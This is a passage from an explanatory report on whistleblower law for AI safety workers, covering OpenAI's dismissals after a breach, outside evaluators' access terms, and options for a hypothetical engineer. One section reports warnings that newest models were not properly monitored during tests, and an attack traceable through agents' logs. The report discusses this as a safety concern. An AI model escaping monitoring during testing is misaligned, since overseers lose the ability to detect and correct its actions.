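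Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish people because it suspects that they will report something. California's Attorney General served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the week of the dismissals. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni because it feared what they would tell the state, they could have a claim even if they had not yet reported anything. The timing is the only public evidence for this theory. Dismissal would also have been a poor way to keep them quiet, since it gave them a grievance and no contract can lawfully stop them from talking to the state about a suspected violation.

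**The cause.** If a court did find a protected report, it would ask whether the report contributed to the dismissals and, if so, whether OpenAI would have dismissed the three anyway. Most of the evidence that would decide this is in OpenAI's files:

- **When the investigation began.** If OpenAI was already looking into the three before any of them made a protected report, its case would be much stronger.
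- **What the rules were.** Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies on the breach investigation "in real time". A written rule that Korbak had read and ignored would help OpenAI, while a rule written afterwards would suggest a pretext.
- **What the three shared.** Section 1102.5 does not protect employees from action over a breach of trade-secret confidentiality, so OpenAI could win on this point if it showed that they had passed on protected details of its infrastructure.
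- **How OpenAI treated other people.** The most useful comparison would be with employees who had opened the wrong email or used disappearing messages but had not criticised the company.

The public evidence about why OpenAI dismissed the three is mixed. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow down the most advanced AI, so speaking up was not enough by itself to get someone fired. But few of those people could have had Korbak's knowledge of the breach or his contact with METR. OpenAI also dismissed Wang at the same time for what seems to be an unrelated fault. That could happen if a single investigation into how staff handled information turned up several different problems, or if the company wanted all three gone and searched until it found a reason to dismiss each of them.

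Outsiders cannot tell whether these dismissals were retaliation, because they do not know what the messages said, what the investigation found or what the executives who made the decision discussed. One of the researchers may also have made a confidential report to a regulator. That would change the analysis, and the public would not normally hear about it.

A whistleblower claim looks weak on the available facts, mainly because there is no sign that any of the three made a protected report. OpenAI could therefore have treated them unfairly without breaking any whistleblower law.

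### The White House accord and the evaluators' terms

The dismissals came as AI companies were promising outside evaluators more access. Altman had said on 12 September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators continuing access similar to employees', as Anthropic had already offered. At the end of the month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of four commitments by major developers, including one to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

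President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a moral obligation gives an evaluator no right to sue if a company shuts it out, and it does not protect employees who talk to one. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, places the dismissals two days after the signing and argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators, then fired people for reportedly doing so. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but the argument assumes that the promise covered what the employees reportedly shared. A company can agree to show an evaluator certain records and still object if an employee passes on others.

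Two announcements that autumn added some detail to the promise. Anthropic described its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has access** | Six METR staff, with access like that of employees; other evaluators have less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
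| **Who may publish** | METR, with no veto for Anthropic; other evaluators have more limited rights | All four, independently |
| **What the company may do** | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger as written. "Confidential information" can cover nearly everything a developer does, and OpenAI's exit papers in 2024 extended the term to the company's philosophies. Much depends on who decides whether a redaction is justified, and on whether the evaluator may tell readers that it disagrees. Delaying a finding could matter as much as redacting it if it concerns a model the company is about to release, although OpenAI may only request a delay.

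One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR, but METR is among the four evaluators in the November agreements.

### Whether evaluators can replace whistleblowers

An outside evaluator has advantages over a lone employee. It can check what several people say against the records, and its staff do not depend on the developer for shares or visas. It can also protect a source. If an engineer tells it which test log to open, it can report what the log contains without mentioning the engineer. In a small team, this may be the safest way to disclose a concern.

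But this works only if staff can talk to the evaluator. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days to examine the Hugging Face breach, and they called the investigation "brief" in their report. An outsider cannot read everything in six days, so someone inside has to explain which records matter and what is missing from them, which was Korbak's job.

Some facts may not be in the records. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Congress in August. An evaluator with complete access to the agents' logs could reconstruct the attack hour by hour and still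 not learn about the warnings unless one of those employees felt free to disclose them.

Outside evaluators also work within limits that don't apply to whistleblowers. The company agrees the scope with them and decides whether to renew the arrangement. An employee who finds a problem outside that scope, or thinks the evaluator missed something, still needs a regulator to report to.

Anthropic compares the METR staff in its offices to resident bank examiners, but employees who report to METR lack the legal protection that covers reports to bank examiners. Bank examiners are public officials, so a California employee who reports a suspected violation to one is reporting to a government agency and is protected by section 1102.5. An employee who tells METR the same thing about an AI developer has no such protection. The law therefore discourages employees from reporting to the outsiders best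 able to understand a technical warning.

Bullock's doubt about protecting disclosures to private groups is partly justified. The term "AI safety organisation" could describe anyone, and even a trustworthy organisation can create problems. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are competitors, so each company needs to be confident that its secrets will not reach the other. A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It would protect an employee who speaks to an evaluator the company has admitted, about a safety matter within the evaluator's scope, if the evaluator has a duty of confidence. Sharing model weights or training methods would still need permission.

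Companies could adopt this rule in their access agreements without waiting for a legislature. Korbak and colleagues urged OpenAI to do something similar by setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Companies would benefit too, because they could discipline an employee for a genuine leak without appearing to punish someone for helping an investigation. To be of much use to staff, the agreements would have to let them speak to the evaluator without a manager present, and let the evaluator report publicly if the company later dismissed one of them.

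## What a person with a safety concern can use in December 2026

These are the main laws in force that can protect someone who reports an AI safety concern. The last column shows whether each one also protects someone who warns of a danger when no law has been broken.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Does a lawful danger count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California Labor Code, section 1102.5** | Employees in any job | Breaches of federal, state or local law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | No |
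| **SB 53 (California)** | Frontier developers' staff who are responsible for critical safety risks | Dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague who can act | Yes, above a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion |
| **New York's general employment law** | Employees and contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | A public body or a supervisor (usually the supervisor first) | Yes |
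| **Illinois Whistleblower Act** | Employees | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | A government agency, a supervisor or a board member | Yes |
| **Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 806 (US)** | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Fraud; breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate | No |
| **Dodd-Frank Act (US)** | Employees who report to the SEC | Securities violations | The SEC | No |
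| **41 U.S.C. 4712 (US)** | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients | Breaches of law related to a federal contract; substantial and specific dangers | Congress, an inspector general, or a company official who investigates misconduct, among others | Yes, though it may have to relate to the contract |
| **Whistleblower Protection Act (US)** | Federal employees | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers | Anyone, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its disclosure | Yes |
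| **EU whistleblower directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act** | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The employer or an authority; the public in limited cases | No |
| **Public Interest Disclosure Act (UK)** | Workers | Crimes, breaches of legal obligations, dangers to health or safety, and other listed wrongs | The employer, a lawyer or a listed regulator; others on stricter conditions | Yes |

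Two state laws will add to these protections on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 copies SB 53's protection for safety staff. It also protects good-faith reports that a developer has broken the new law. It does not list who may receive these reports, so it may cover reports to journalists. New York's RAISE Act creates new safety duties, and workers there will be able to report breaches of them.

### The outdated test in four jobs

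Suppose the engineer had discovered the outdated test in December 2026, again nine days before the release. She works for a large frontier developer. She knows that the safety report relies on an old version of the model, and she fears that the new version is more dangerous.

If she is on the risk team in California, both Californian laws apply. Section 1102.5 protects a report that the company is breaching SB 53 by ignoring its safety framework. SB 53 also lets her report a catastrophic danger, but a score of 38 on an old version, with no score for the new one, is weak evidence of a "specific and substantial danger". She would do better to report the breach first and add the danger as the reason it matters.

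The company could argue that it had not yet broken any rule because it had not released the model. But Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in something that would break the law, such as signing off on the safety report.

If she is a product engineer in California, she may not count as a "covered employee" under SB 53, so she should rely on section 1102.5 alone. She can still report the breach. LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, if they are reporting a violation of law.

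A product engineer whose only concern is the danger has a harder problem. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support organisations, suggests that failing to safeguard a model, especially when the company knows how people are misusing it, could break laws such as California's computer-crime statute or the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This is worth raising with a lawyer, but those laws are mainly about breaking into computers and may not cover a weak safeguard.

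If she is a contractor for an outside evaluator, she has the least protection. California's laws do not apply to her dealings with the developer, because she is not its employee. According to LawAI, SB 53 does not protect evaluators from retaliation even when they take part in a government investigation. Sarbanes-Oxley might help if the developer is listed and pays the evaluator for substantial work, but she would probably have to show that she is really the evaluator's employee. New York law would protect a contractor there against the evaluator she works for, but the developer could still cut off the evaluator's access.

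For someone who works for an evaluator, the best first step is usually to tell the evaluator's leadership, who negotiated the access agreement and may have the right to publish the findings.

If she is an employee in the EU, the directive protects her whatever her job, because failing to assess the new version properly would breach the AI Act. But the AI Office can take fourteen days to decide whether it can handle a report, so she should also report internally if she wants the test repeated before the release.

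### Decisions to make before reporting

This is general information, not legal advice. A contract, a job title or the location of an office can change the answer.

A person with a safety concern should first decide which lawyer to call, before reporting the concern internally or externally. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* warns that even raising a concern internally may expose someone to retaliation. A lawyer can consult technical experts under legal privilege, which makes it harder for the employer to obtain those conversations later. A lawyer can also deal with an agency without revealing the client's name. AIWI says that most insiders seek support far too late, though it gives no figures.

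The engineer should first describe her concern to a lawyer in general terms, because the federal immunity for showing trade secrets to a lawyer may not apply if the danger breaks no law. Nine days is long enough for a first consultation. If she had only hours, a short written report to a superior would be the safest choice, since most of the laws in the table cover reports to a superior.

She then has to choose a recipient whom the law recognises and who can act in time. Her company can repeat the test in two days, while a state office may not have read her report by then. If she distrusts everyone in her management chain, she can use the anonymous channel or call the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. LawAI notes that the hotline refers calls to the appropriate authority. If the company has also misled investors, she should tell the SEC directly to gain Dodd-Frank's protection.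 A report to a friend at METR would not be protected.

**Records.** She can normally keep her own employment contract, share-grant papers, visa documents and performance reviews. She can also keep a dated diary of whom she told and how they responded, leaving out technical details. Copying the test log is much riskier because it may breach trade-secret confidentiality. The defence funds that AIWI lists also will not support the disclosure of illegally obtained information.

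Giving the log's location and the identifiers of the two versions is usually enough for an investigator to request the original. If she fears that someone will delete the original, her lawyer can write to the company to demand that it preserve the evidence. She should avoid searching through files she has no work reason to open. OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang after she opened an executive's email, which she says she did by mistake.

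A person with a safety concern should contact a lawyer from her own device and account, because an employer can often read what is sent on its machines, and a court may decide that emails sent from them to a lawyer were not confidential. A personal phone with the company's management software on it is not fully private either. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that employers' use of AI and surveillance has raised the risks for people who talk to outsiders. She should not move company files onto her own device, since that would give the employer a separate complaint against her.

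AIWI's *Third Opinion*, the guide to its question service, recommends using a public network that the person doesn't regularly visit. It also suggests rewriting questions with a language model that runs on the person's own computer, so that nobody can recognise their writing style. Disappearing messages protect against a stolen phone, but deleting relevant messages once a lawsuit is likely can damage a case.

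Before reporting a safety concern, an employee should check when her next shares vest, whether she can sell the ones she has, and how long she would have to exercise any options after leaving. These facts affect when to report and help her lawyer calculate how much to claim. Waiting two weeks for shares to vest may be reasonable if the concern is a slow decline in standards, but it makes no sense if the concern is about a release nine days away.

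Someone on an H-1B, L-1 or O-1 visa should also see an immigration lawyer, because after losing the job they usually have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. In California, both the product engineer and the risk team can ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation, which could keep the visa valid.

Unlike the EU directive, SB 53 doesn't protect a whistleblower's relatives, and LawAI points out that in many San Francisco area couples, both spouses work in AI. The engineer should find out whether her report could affect her partner's job. If the company dismisses her, she shouldn't sign anything until her lawyer has read it, even if the deadline is short.

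### Where to get help

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a good place to start for someone who does not know whom to ask. Its Contact Hub describes seven organisations, including their fees, the countries they cover and the kinds of cases they take. Most have no AI specialists, so AIWI offers to bring in technical experts. AIWI does not act as anyone's lawyer. Conversations with it have no legal privilege and could be disclosed in court, so it asks people not to describe their concern when they get in touch.

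Third Opinion is for people who are unsure whether they have a concern. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched the service in December 2024 (OAISIS, 2024). The person submits a question through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and leaves out anything confidential or identifying. AIWI helps refine the question on an anonymous call, finds independent experts and passes on their answers. It deletes the exchange after 21 days without activity.

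The engineer could ask after how much further training a developer should repeat a test for dangerous abilities, but not whether her company's report was misleading, because that would reveal too much. Answers can take several weeks, although AIWI says it can try to work faster. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert, that the expert will be right or that the person will remain anonymous. Its pages give no figures for how many people have used the service.

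AIWI's defence grants page is a guide to money that other organisations provide. It lists three funds, all of which also offer free legal advice, an anonymous first consultation and grants for costs that a person expects but has not yet paid:

- **LASST** specialises in AI safety and covers legal issues in the United States. It pays outside lawyers and other costs of a case, but not living expenses, security or counselling.
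- **Psst** can pay for all of those, though its help with outside lawyers' fees is limited. It also runs an encrypted "safe" where workers can deposit information and wait. If someone else deposits a similar concern, Psst can match the two so that neither has to come forward alone.
- **The Signals Network** has supported whistleblowers since 2017 and is strong on working with the media. It can provide lawyers, safe housing and money, but not long-term living expenses. It took about 40 cases in a recent year, a third of them in technology.

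Each fund decides whom to help and how much to pay, so a person who reports a concern can't count on getting a grant. Psst's matching would suit a worker who suspects a pattern across several teams. It is a poor fit for the engineer, because only five people normally read the test log and the release might come before any of the others used the safe.

Whistleblower Aid provides lawyers, mainly in the United States, and about half its cases concern technology. Its clients have included Frances Haugen of Facebook and Peiter Zatko of Twitter. According to AIWI's *Whistleblower Aid* profile, it accepts anonymous enquiries and charges nothing except a small share of any SEC award. It therefore suits someone whose concern also involves investors.

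The National Whistleblower Center is more useful to people who want to change the law. It backed AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies, and Gitau and colleagues direct supporters of the federal bill to the Center's campaign page, where they can write to senators. In the UK, the charity Protect gives free advice on about 3,000 cases a year. It isn't a law firm but can refer people to one.

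These caseload figures come from the organisations themselves or from AIWI, which wants people to use their services. The figures show that the organisations are active, but not how many clients had AI safety concerns or how many kept their jobs.

### What protection cannot repair

A retaliation case can take years even if the worker wins, and Trevor Murray's case against UBS lasted eleven. AIWI puts legal fees in retaliation cases at $20,000 to $200,000. A worker who wins can often recover them from the employer, but someone has to pay them in the meantime, which is when grants matter most. Settling may be sensible for someone who needs money or a new job soon, even if it means that no court decides who was right.

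Lawyers also disagree about whether a worker can recover lost equity. Ganz and Koch think existing case law makes recovery likely, while Gitau and colleagues, writing less than two weeks later, call the law on unvested equity unsettled. Koch worked on both documents. The difference may be mostly one of emphasis, since courts can agree that a dismissed worker should be compensated for lost shares but disagree about shares that had not vested. A worker therefore can't be certain of recovering their value. Even a full award could come after the chance to sell at a high price has passed.

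Damage to a career is the hardest loss to repair, because a court can order one employer to reinstate a worker but cannot make others want to hire them. AIWI cites an average fall in income of 7 to 10 per cent a year. For an engineer on Anthropic's reported median of $557,000, that would be about $39,000 to $56,000 a year. However, the average doesn't come from AI engineers, who may find new work more easily or have fewer employers to choose from.

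Some people who spoke out have stayed in the industry. Shane Jones, who exposed safety flaws in a Microsoft image generator, still worked at Microsoft when AIWI last updated its grants page in November 2025. By then William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, signed *A Right to Warn* and testified to the Senate, had a job at Anthropic. AIWI chose these cases to show that whistleblowing has an impact, and both men were well known. An engineer who leaves after making a confidential report has no public record to explain why, and may find it harder to persuade her next employer that she did nothing wrong.
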